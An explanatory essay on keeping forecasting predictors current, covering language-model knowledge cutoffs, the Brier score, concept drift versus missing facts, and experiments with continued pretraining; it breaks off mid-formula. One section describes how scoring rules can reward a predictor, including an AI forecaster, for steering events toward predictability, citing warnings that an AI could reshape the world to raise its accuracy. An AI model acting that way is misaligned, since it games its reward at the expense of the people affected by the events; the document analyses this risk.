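# Missing facts and changed relations: two reasons to update a predictor

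## How a predictor goes out of date, and why the repair matters

A predictor takes an input and gives a probability for an outcome. Credit scores, spam filters and weather models are predictors in this sense. Engineers fit a predictor to past cases, where the input and the outcome are both on record, and then use it on new cases whose outcomes aren't known yet. The world keeps changing after the fitting stops, so a predictor that nobody updates tends to get worse. Updating it is often routine maintenance, but it becomes difficult when people act on the forecasts. The forecasts may then have partly caused the newest outcomes, which are the ones an engineer would most like to train on.

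Language models that forecast world events are a recent kind of predictor. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one on questions about real events. The model receives only information from before the forecast date and outputs a probability. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule computes a reward from the forecast and the outcome, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase that reward. This training improved the forecasting score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by 27%, and the trained model outperformed a model from the same family about seven times its size.

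An invented hospital risk score is a more everyday example. It uses a patient's age, diagnoses, test results and earlier admissions to estimate the probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. Nurses call every patient whose score is above 30%. A month later, the hospital knows which patients were readmitted.

In both cases, the training signal comes from comparing an earlier forecast with what then happened, and is used to adjust the predictor. A resolved outcome is what happened, once it is known and used as the label for that forecast.

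### Knowledge cutoffs

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a large body of text that ends at a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists one date per model (January 2026 for Claude Fable 5) and warns that a model may not be aware of later events. A forecaster built on such a model relies on knowledge of the world as of around that date, unless someone gives it newer documents.

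A model's stated cutoff date is only a rough guide to what it knows. Anthropic's developer documentation says that the training text for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguished a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff, the date at which its knowledge of a particular resource ends, and found the two far apart for many models. This is partly because a web crawl from a given month contains many older pages, and partly because duplicate documents are imperfectly removed. Someone asking for tax advice could believe that a model knows the 2023 rules when it knows those of 2022.

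*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events to find the dates at which their answers abruptly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI declares a cutoff in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, a partial one in February 2023 and a near-total one in December 2024, which may mean that a first round of training ended early and a later round added less data. A model's own answer about its cutoff can also be wrong. Grok-4, from xAI, gave November 2023, about a year too early.

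A model's knowledge can also end at different times for different kinds of fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching OpenAI's stated cutoff. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. But Pęzik and colleagues, using news events, put the same model's likely cutoff at October 2023. Both measurements may well be right. Thousands of documents mention a big news story, while relatively few mention the average exchange rate for one month, so a model can know about major events in 2023 but lack economic figures from 2022.

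A model sometimes also has information from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm this as a leak, because in October the press was already discussing a visit and the model's answer might have been a guess.

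This matters for backtesting, which means training or testing a predictor on resolved events using only information from before each event. If the model's training data included the answer, recall is scored as forecasting skill. GPT-5 picked the right value for 61% of the economic facts it had answered that it did not know, compared with about 27% for guessing. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as of a past date, the share of its answers that reported prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Paleka and colleagues point out that the firm limit on what a model can know is its release date, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its system prompt.

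### What the Brier score rewards

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over many questions. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, the baseline that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives for a forecaster without skill. Training often uses the negative of the score as a reward.

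Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, whatever anyone says about it. A forecast $p$ then has an expected score of

$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2.$$

Saying 30% gives 0.21. Saying 10% gives 0.25, and so does saying 50%. For any true chance $q$ the expected score works out as

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when $p=q$. The second term is due to the randomness of the event. Stating the true chance is therefore the best possible answer, and a scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

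The argument treats $q$ as fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption without comment, but that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956 as the condition that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

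### When the forecast can move the event

Now let the chance of the event depend on the forecast, so that announcing $p$ makes the chance $f(p)$. The expected score becomes

$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

The forecast can now affect the second term. This term is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain, so a forecast can score better by pushing the event's probability toward 0 or 1.

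Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. The assumed response is $f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$, and putting a few forecasts through it gives these scores:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once published | Expected Brier score |
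|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are honest in the sense that they come true as stated. Their scores differ widely, and the best score of all comes from forecasting a certain run, which overstates the danger by five points and leaves the bank with almost no chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some pattern of response under which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, similarly concluded that such rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world when forecasting yes-or-no events.

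When a forecast affects the outcome, there may be no accurate forecast to give. In a stylised Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast above 50% that cases will surge leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents the surge. At 50% or below, the government does nothing and cases surge. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and the one with the best Brier score is exactly 50%, even though a surge is then certain.

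A predictor can also improve its score by making later questions easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its accuracy by learning its readers' tastes better, but also by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

### Publishing, recording and training

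These calculations are about what a score rewards. Whether the reward ever reaches the predictor depends on what its owners do with the outcomes.

In the hospital example, publishing a score changes what happens because a nurse makes a phone call in response. Recording the outcome a month later changes nothing further, since the hospital can audit the score, find problems with it and leave it unchanged. The score's influence on outcomes enters the training signal only when someone uses those outcomes to change the predictor or to choose between versions of it.

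Choosing between versions of a predictor is easy to overlook because it does not look like training. Suppose the hospital tries two versions of the score on similar wards, with patients who have a 28% chance of returning, and a nurse's call cuts that chance to 15%. One version correctly predicts 28%, so no call follows, and its expected Brier score is 0.202. The other predicts 31%, which prompts a call. The chance of return drops to 15%, and the expected Brier score is 0.153, which is better (lower) even though the forecast is now off by 16 points. A manager who chooses by Brier score will therefore keep the version that overstated the risk. The patients benefit in this case, but the manager selected for predictability. Where a high risk score leads doctors to withhold treatment, the same procedure could favour a version that makes bad outcomes more certain.

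Krueger and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. Their predictor had to forecast two random quantities, both averaging zero, so the right forecast for each was zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one quantity removed the randomness from the other at the next step, so the predictor could get a better score later by accepting a worse one now. Plain gradient training, which adjusts the predictor by comparing each forecast with its immediate outcome, did not teach it to do this. The researchers then trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners often did make the higher forecasts, even though the measure of error had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier and faster. The simulation was designed to include drift, so the experiment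 shows that selection can amplify influence but gives little evidence of how large that influence would be on a real platform.

A predictor can therefore train on outcomes it has influenced without being taught to influence them. *FutureWorld* (2026) runs the forecasting loop live for eight consecutive days, with an agent predicting real events, waiting for them to resolve and training on the results. The agent makes several attempts at each question, all scored against the same outcome, so no attempt scores higher than the others by having influenced the event. If the agent had many readers, though, its earlier forecasts would have helped produce that shared outcome, and training would pull the next version toward it.

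The safest course would be to keep such outcomes out of training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI built to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. They propose a fixed training objective on a static dataset, with no feedback from the world. They acknowledge that the system's predictions could still influence events when people read them, but training would not reward the system for that influence. However, a static dataset becomes more out of date over time.

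### Two ways of going out of date

Some of that ageing is stale knowledge, which is error that arises because the predictor lacks facts about the present state of the world. A forecaster that lacks the news of last week's resignation will misjudge this week's vote, however well it models parliaments. Pęzik and colleagues found a medical example in which Llama 3.1, when asked about a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood, answered from older American thresholds and did not mention the stricter European limit of February 2024.

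A predictor can also have every fact it was built to use and still go wrong, because those facts no longer point to the same outcome. Suppose that heart patients with two earlier admissions used to come back 40% of the time, and that a new drug brings this down to 25%. The patient's record looks the same as before and the score still says 40%. This is a changed relation: the probability of the outcome given the input has shifted. (The drug is itself a fact that someone could tell the predictor about, so the line between the two is less clean than it first appears.)

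*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent on resolved questions, attributes better forecasts to finding the relevant information and turning it into an accurate probability. Stale knowledge is a failure of the first ability. Newly written documents seem the natural remedy, because they are plentiful and reading them does not require scoring the predictor on events it may have influenced. A changed relation disrupts the second ability, and the obvious way to relearn it is from recent resolved outcomes. In the hospital, the score influenced which patients the nurses called, so it may also have influenced those outcomes.

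A developer who wants a predictor that is current but is never rewarded for influencing outcomes therefore needs to know whether it is out of date because it lacks recent facts or because a relation it learned has changed. The developer also needs to know whether either problem ever requires training on outcomes that the predictor itself could have altered.

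## Telling missing facts from a changed relation

Whether the new heart drug counts as a changed relation or a missing fact depends on the inputs to the hospital's score.

### Input shift and changed relation

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

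$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs. $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the outcome given the input, which a predictor is trained to estimate. An input shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A changed relation is a change in $P(y\mid x)$.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a changed relation. Two products occur equally often, and 10% of each are defective. The maker then improves one product, halving its defect rate. The mix of products is unchanged, but a forecast of 10% is now too high for the improved one. If the maker had instead produced more of one product without changing its quality, that would have been an input shift, and 10% would still be right for both. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the two changes often happen together.

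An input shift would not harm a predictor that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ perfectly, but real predictors learn it well only where they had many training cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained income classifiers on a sample of mostly younger Californians and tested them on mostly older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and their analysis attributed none of the loss to a changed relation. The classifiers needed more training data on older people, but what they had learned about younger people was still true.

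Researchers define drift terms differently. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, including an input shift. Webb and colleagues do the same and call a change in $P(y\mid x)$ "class drift", while complaining that the field uses its terms inconsistently. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, reserve "real concept drift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays fixed. A paper may therefore report concept drift when the relation between $x$ and $y$ has not changed.

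### Hidden contexts

The split also depends on what counts as input. Let $c$ be a context variable, meaning a fact about the world that affects the outcome and may or may not be among the predictor's inputs. If the effect of the context is constant, the relation at time $t$ is

$$P_t(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P_t(c\mid x).$$

The first factor on the right is the chance of the outcome given the input and the context. The second is how common each context is at time $t$ among cases with that input. Only the second factor depends on time, but when it changes, the left-hand side generally changes too. This is a changed relation for a predictor that receives only $x$, but only an input shift for one that also receives $c$, because $P(y\mid x,c)$ stays the same and only the mix of cases changes.

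Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attributed drift to contexts that the learner cannot see. For example, rules for predicting the weather vary with the season, and "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Kubat had met the problem in a system that shared out work among computers. The right rule for identifying overloaded machines depended on the mix of disk, processor and memory use, but the system could observe only the lengths of various queues.

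Widmer and Kubat dealt with this by learning from a stream of cases in which the correct answer arrived right after each guess. Their programs kept a window of recent cases and shrank it by a fifth when accuracy fell or the number of rules suddenly grew, since either could mean that the context had changed. One version also stored its old rules and tried them again in case a former context had returned. The programs relied on resolved outcomes to detect these changes, and would have needed those outcomes less if they could have observed the context directly.

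Later authors turned the idea into a formal assumption. Lesort and colleagues assume that a single hidden context variable accounts for every change in the data, and give the example of a user whose mood determines which recommendations they like. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) assumes that the proportions of hidden subgroups change while everything within each subgroup stays the same.

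A hidden context causes the most trouble when it affects both the input and the outcome, which makes it a confounder. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients are severely ill and that doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Treated patients then recover 58% of the time and untreated patients 72%, because most of the treated are severely ill. If severe cases later fall to a fifth of all patients, the two figures become 70% and about 78%. A predictor whose only input is whether a patient was treated would have to revise both forecasts, although the treatment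 works as before and doctors still give it by the same rule.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated a similar case. They fitted a linear model to data from several environments that differed in the average of a hidden variable. Within each environment the outcome rose with the input, but the model predicted that it would fall as the input rose. Adding summary statistics about each environment's inputs corrected the direction, and adding a visible variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions further.

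Liu and colleagues trained an income classifier on data from 20,000 Californians and applied it to Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was 10.3 points lower, mostly because of a changed relation. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education, which suggested that language might matter. The census survey had recorded how well people spoke English, but the standard dataset left it out. When they added it, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Presumably this worked because Californians also differ in how well they speak English, so the classifier could learn how that relates to income.

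The inputs can also change unintentionally. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) considers what happens when hospitals change which measurements they take or how often they see patients. The relation between a patient's full condition and survival may stay the same, but the relation between the recorded part of that condition and survival changes.

### The committee bill

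An invented legislature shows how much a missing fact can cost. A predictor forecasts whether a bill that has cleared committee will pass. Under unified government, in which one party controls both the executive and the legislature, the chance is 0.8. Under divided government it is 0.3. The predictor's input describes the bill but not who governs, and 90% of its training cases came from periods of unified government, so it forecasts

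$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.3=0.75.$$

An election then produces a divided government. Later, the legislature changes its procedure, nobody reports the change, and the chance of passing rises to 0.5.

| Situation | Forecast | True chance | Expected Brier score | Best attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided government, predictor lacks this fact | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4125 | 0.21 |
| Divided government, predictor has this fact and knows its effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
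| Procedure changes, predictor still knows who governs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The missing variable mattered very little during the training period. A constant forecast of 0.75 scored 0.1875 on average, and a predictor that switched between 0.8 and 0.3 as appropriate would have scored 0.165, so omitting the variable added 0.0225 to the score. After the election, the omission adds 0.2025, nine times as much. An engineer who tested the predictor before the election would have had little reason to add the variable.

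Supplying the new fact removes this loss of accuracy completely, but only because the predictor has already learned how divided government affects a bill. It could have learned this from the 10% of training cases that came from such periods, if those cases were labeled. A language model might have learned it from political commentary. A predictor that learned only the average of 0.75 could not use the fact that government is now divided.

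After the procedural change, by contrast, the predictor is right about who governs, so a reminder would not improve its forecast. Its expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.29. Half of that 0.08 increase comes from the outdated forecast. The other half arises because an event with a 50% chance is harder to predict than one with a 30% chance, and updating the predictor would not remove it. A worse score therefore does not prove that a predictor is out of date.

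### Three cases

In the first case, the context changes to a value that the training data already cover, as when government becomes divided and the data include earlier divided governments. In the formula, $P_t(c\mid x)$ has changed but $P(y\mid x,c)$ has not, so the missing fact explains all of the avoidable error. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count the yearly cycle of hot summers and cool winters as drift, calling it "just part of the concept". Lesort and colleagues compare a world with a finite set of contexts to a building that a robot explores. Once the robot has been in every room, it already knows any room it enters.

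The context can also take a value that never occurred in training. Suppose the election leaves no party with a majority, and two rivals form a grand coalition for the first time. Even after the predictor receives this news, it has no record of how bills fare under such a coalition. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that where new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, the old data are compatible with any value of $P(y\mid x)$. The usual measure of how far the relation has changed is then undefined, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one.

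Their solution is to compare new cases with nearby old ones, pairing them so that the total distance is small. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on what counts as near. A coalition resembles unified government because the executive has a majority, and it resembles divided government because rival parties have to agree. If the true chance under a coalition is 0.6, the expected score is 0.28 when we treat it as unified and 0.33 when we treat it as divided, while the best attainable score is 0.24. The missing fact therefore explains why the old forecast failed but doesn't determine what the new forecast should be.

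The pandemic had the same structure. *Explanation Shift* (2023) classifies buying behaviour before, during and after COVID-19 as a concept shift. But the pandemic was also a fact that anyone could have put into a sales forecaster in March 2020. The difficulty was that sales records from 2019 didn't show how a lockdown affects demand.

Finally, the effect of a context can change while the context stays the same. The new procedure changed how divided government affects bills in this way. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so the same dose has less effect. Here $P(y\mid x,c)$ has changed, and no fact about $c$ can explain the error.

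One way to tell a familiar context from a changed effect is to compare only cases that share a context. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) uses this idea in an alarm that goes off only when the data change in a way that a change in context can't explain. For the legislature, this means comparing bills under the present divided government with bills under earlier divided governments. If 30% passed then, a 30% pass rate now means the predictor only lacked a fact, while a 50% rate means the effect of divided government has changed.

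The comparison needs more than a few resolved outcomes. If each bill still had a 30% chance of passing, there would be about a 15% chance that five or more of the next ten would pass, but less than a 1% chance that twenty or more of the next forty would. Without any record of who governed, more outcomes would show that the pass rate had fallen but not why. Similarly, Barboza and colleagues point out that when nobody has observed a confounder, observational data alone cannot establish that the underlying effect stayed the same.

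A wrong diagnosis can lead to an update that makes the predictor worse. Barboza and colleagues simulated several kinds of drift and tracked a decision tree that updates with each new case, with and without a detector that triggers a reset when errors rise. They suggest that discarding old knowledge helps when the new relation contradicts the old one, and that gradual updating works better when new cases fall in a region the model had not seen. In some of their simulations, the resets seemed to lower accuracy just after the change. An engineer who reset the bill predictor when government became divided would erase the record of earlier divided governments that it needs.

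### Whether enough context removes the problem

One objection to treating a changed effect as a separate case is that, with enough context, every changed relation seems to become a missing fact. The legislature's new procedure is itself a fact about the world. If $c$ had included the legislature's procedure as well as who governs, $P(y\mid x,c)$ would have stayed constant. The same is true of the heart drug, and of drug resistance if a laboratory can measure it.

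Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, provide definitions that support the most general form of the objection. They treat the time of each observation as a random variable and define drift as statistical dependence between the data and time. The relation between input and outcome is unchanged if the outcome is independent of time once the input is known. An engineer could therefore eliminate changed relations by adding the date to the inputs, because the outcome cannot depend any further on time once the date is known.

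The objection is right about definitions, because whether a relation counts as changed always depends on which inputs are listed. But adding the date as an input does not repair any forecasts, because tomorrow's date never appears in the training data. The changed effect is only redescribed as the effect at a new date, and the predictor still lacks the number it needs for that date. A date is useful to the extent that something about it recurs, such as the season or the day of the week.

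A missing fact can repair a forecast only if somebody has recorded it. Nobody reported the legislature's new procedure, and few datasets include a user's mood. Lu and colleagues note that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. An imperfect record can still help, as the stand-in variable did in the simulation by Reddy and colleagues. Someone also has to work out which record is relevant. Liu and colleagues found that adding English proficiency brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where the Californian classifier had also done badly.

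The fact's effect must also be known already. Barboza and colleagues describe a product whose demand depends only on its price until a new tax policy begins to affect it too. The tax is public, so a forecaster can know about it from the first day, but may need to see some sales to learn how strongly buyers react.

Even rough knowledge of an effect is valuable because the Brier score penalises the square of the error. Suppose a newspaper reports the new procedure before any bill has gone through it, and a forecaster reasons that bills should now pass more easily and moves from 0.3 to 0.4. That is only halfway to the true chance of 0.5, but the expected score improves from 0.29 to 0.26, which removes three quarters of the avoidable loss. The forecaster could also have misjudged the direction of the effect, and without outcomes would have had little means of finding out.

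The heart drug can meet both conditions. If a published trial reports how far the drug cuts readmissions, and the hospital's patients resemble those in the trial, then a predictor given the trial report and each patient's prescriptions can make the right forecast without training on the hospital's recent outcomes. The trial's researchers still had to wait to see which of their patients were readmitted, but the hospital's score had no influence on those patients.

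## What fresh text repairs in language-model forecasters

Fresh text means documents written after a language model's training data ends. A developer can give it to the model in two ways. The model can read the documents before it forecasts, like the hospital predictor that receives the trial report, or the developer can resume training the model on the documents so that it predicts their words better. Neither method requires scored forecasts, and several recent experiments measure how much each one helps.

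### Five years of questions from the news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built a collection of forecasting questions called Daily Oracle. For every day from January 2020 to December 2024, they took six articles from American outlets such as CNN and NPR. A language model then wrote questions that each article answers, worded as if the events were still to come. One question was whether a committee of the US House would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. After filtering, 31,510 questions remained, 16,783 of them true/false and 14,727 multiple choice with four options.

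The researchers tested eight models, all released by mid-2024, so the results may not hold for later ones. They compared three conditions. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, a search program added the five articles that best matched the question, all published before the day the answer appeared. Some of these runs also excluded articles published after a fixed date, such as September 2023. In the third, the model received the source article, which contains the answer, so it only had to find the answer in the text.

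With no articles, average true/false accuracy fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, about the level of guessing. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, against 25% for guessing. Much of this decline has little to do with forecasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024, so it could have included reports of most of the events in question. The drop in the model's true/false accuracy from 81% in 2020 to 74% in 2023 therefore reflects weaker recall of recent events. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data covers the years up to 2021 more densely, partly because many websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT appeared.

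Models' accuracy often declined faster after their cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and by about 19% a year afterwards, but its true/false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before.

Retrieved articles helped some models. Mixtral-8x7B became more accurate as it received more recent articles, but its accuracy dropped just after the articles' cutoff date. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with retrieved articles than without them, perhaps because the search returned irrelevant ones. Accuracy declined over the years regardless of the cutoff date. When given the source article, models reached around 90% accuracy, but most still became less accurate over time.

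### Why accuracy fell

Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to missing facts about recent events and outdated internal representations of language. They attribute the decline that remains when a model is given the source article to outdated representations, since the article supplies the missing fact. They recommend continued pretraining, which means resuming the original training on newer text.

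Independent evidence suggests that language itself drifts enough to affect prediction. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small model on web text from each of many years and measured how well each one predicted text from the other years. Prediction got worse as the gap between the years grew, and it was worse for later text than for earlier text. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that such drift causes a larger model to misread an article.

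Some of the decline comes from how Dai and colleagues scored refusals. They counted "I cannot predict the future" as an error, and two models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, refused roughly 10 to 30% of the true/false questions. Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly average on these questions fell by 11.9 points across all eight models and by 9.5 points without those two. The decline also persisted when the researchers excluded refusals, so refusals explain only a small part of it.

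In October 2024 the researchers also replaced the models that wrote and filtered the questions with newer ones. Measured by yearly averages, nearly four fifths of the decline had happened by 2023, so the switch can't explain most of it. But it may have distorted the final figures. Multiple-choice accuracy ended the period at 51.69%, above its 2024 average of about 48%, while true/false accuracy ended below its 2024 average. The newer models might, for example, have written less plausible wrong options.

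The questions could also have become harder for reasons unrelated to the models' age. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Accuracy rose with the article's date when the models answered news questions from memory, but fell with the paper's date when they had to identify the work a passage cited. The mix of topics in Daily Oracle stayed fairly stable, which counts against a large change in difficulty. But when four people checked 60 of the questions, they barely agreed on whether a question had been unanswerable before its article came out. Dai and colleagues also tried questions that people had submitted to forecasting sites, and found no clear trend over time. They attribute this to poor questions and thin coverage of the early years, which is reasonable, but the evidence for a smooth decline still comes from one way of writing questions.

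Newer models show a similar pattern on questions written by people. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared five leading models with a crowd of forecasters, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did worse relative to the crowd on later questions. The models could not have memorised the answers, so Zhang and Stadie attribute the decline to the models having more information about the period near their cutoff. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leaked answers, so the change in slope at a model's cutoff in Daily Oracle does not measure forecasting skill.

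The decline without articles is probably real and mostly due to missing facts. The decline with the source article is weaker evidence for outdated representations, because later articles may be harder to read. Thomas and colleagues found, for instance, that web documents have grown longer since 2013. Giving the same articles to an older and a newer version of one model would help distinguish between these explanations.

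### Why misreading an article is not a changed relation

Even if Dai and colleagues are right about representations, the relation between input and outcome has not changed. In the source-article condition, the input is a question together with a report of what happened. If the question is whether a committee will vote unanimously and the article reports that it did, the answer is yes, whether the article is from 2020 or 2024. A perfect reader would make no more mistakes on the later articles than on the earlier ones. But the later articles contain new names and topics, and the model has had little training on them. This is an input shift, like the one that hurt the income classifiers trained mostly on younger Californians.

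A changed relation, such as the one that followed the legislature's new procedure, would cause errors even in a forecaster that understood the text perfectly. Reading comprehension tests can't detect this problem because their answers are in the text.

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose, continued pretraining, also uses only text. The model receives a document piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. It doesn't ask the model for forecasts or use Brier scores. The model can still learn what happened because the documents report outcomes, and if a published forecast helped cause an event, the reports will reflect that influence too.

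### Continued training on dated text

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried this remedy on six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on educational web pages crawled after its cutoff, up to June 2025. They tested each model on the same Daily Oracle questions before and after the update, so harder questions cannot explain a difference in its results.

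The researchers scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a model gives the same answer to nearly every question. On questions about events after the cutoff, five of the six models improved, and the average gain was 0.043. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09, while the smallest Llama model lost 0.01. Part of the improvement did not come from new knowledge. Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60 on the true/false questions, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%, which suggests that it had also stopped favouring one of the two answers.

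The new web pages could have contained the answers to many of these questions. Öncel and colleagues therefore tested the models' ability to forecast with further questions, written from pages published after the last page in the training text. Five of the six models improved again, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, had originally trained on the most text, and its score fell by 0.007. When the researchers retrained two of the models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so some of the individual gains could be noise. They also reported each model at its best setting, which probably inflates the results slightly. Still, this is fairly good evidence that training on text about the recent past helps models, at least small ones, forecast what comes next.

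Each update also overwrote some of a model's earlier knowledge. On true/false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo2-7B changed 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 13% from right to wrong. Across 191 trained versions of the models, for each additional answer that turned right, roughly 0.6 turned wrong. Average scores on older events nevertheless held steady or rose for most models. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the crawl, because earlier crawls had already visited 60 to 70% of its addresses, so the models were trained on much of the old material again.

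A deployed forecaster would need such updates repeatedly. After updates in three six-month instalments, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.589 on questions from the first half of 2025. Training on all the text at once gave 0.591, and no update gave 0.507. The score on questions from 2020 to 2023 barely changed.

The newest text is usually the best choice for continued training. When Thomas and colleagues continued training on biomedical abstracts, the most recent year always gave the best predictions of the next year's text. For arXiv papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, the most recent year was best in 12 of 18 comparisons.

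Öncel and colleagues recommend choosing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each document changes the model, by testing on recent questions whose answers are known. A developer who follows this advice trains the model only on text, but the known outcomes still affect which version the developer selects. As with the two hospital scores, it then matters whether the predictor could have influenced those outcomes.

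### A replay of early 2026

In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested what newer models can achieve by reading alone. They replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents, which are language models that can run searches and keep notes. The agents had to answer 330 open-ended questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. An agent could give up to five answers to each question, assign each a probability, and revise them until the question resolved.

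The simulation began on 24 December 2025 with an archive of about seven million articles, and each simulated day added nearly 3,000 more. When a question resolved, the agent saw the correct answer and its own score. The events had already happened, so the agents' forecasts could not affect them. Goel and colleagues limit their method to settings where forecasts do not affect events.

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 24.8% of the questions. This fell to 17.9% when the researchers stopped supplying new articles, so three months of news added about seven points. When they asked GPT 5.5 about each question separately, one day before it resolved, it reached 31.2%. The agent in the daily run had access to the same articles by that day, so its accuracy was about six points below what the same model could achieve with them. It may have stuck too closely to its earlier forecasts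 or not returned to every question in time, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

When the researchers replaced the agent's own searches with a single query based on the question's title, accuracy roughly halved. The archive was the same, but the single query retrieved much less of the relevant material.

To see whether agents could recover from a bad start, Goel and colleagues gave five of them the same opening forecasts, taken from the weakest, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. They measured the result with a reversed Brier score, in which higher is better:

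$$1-\sum_{o}\,(p_o-y_o)^2.$$

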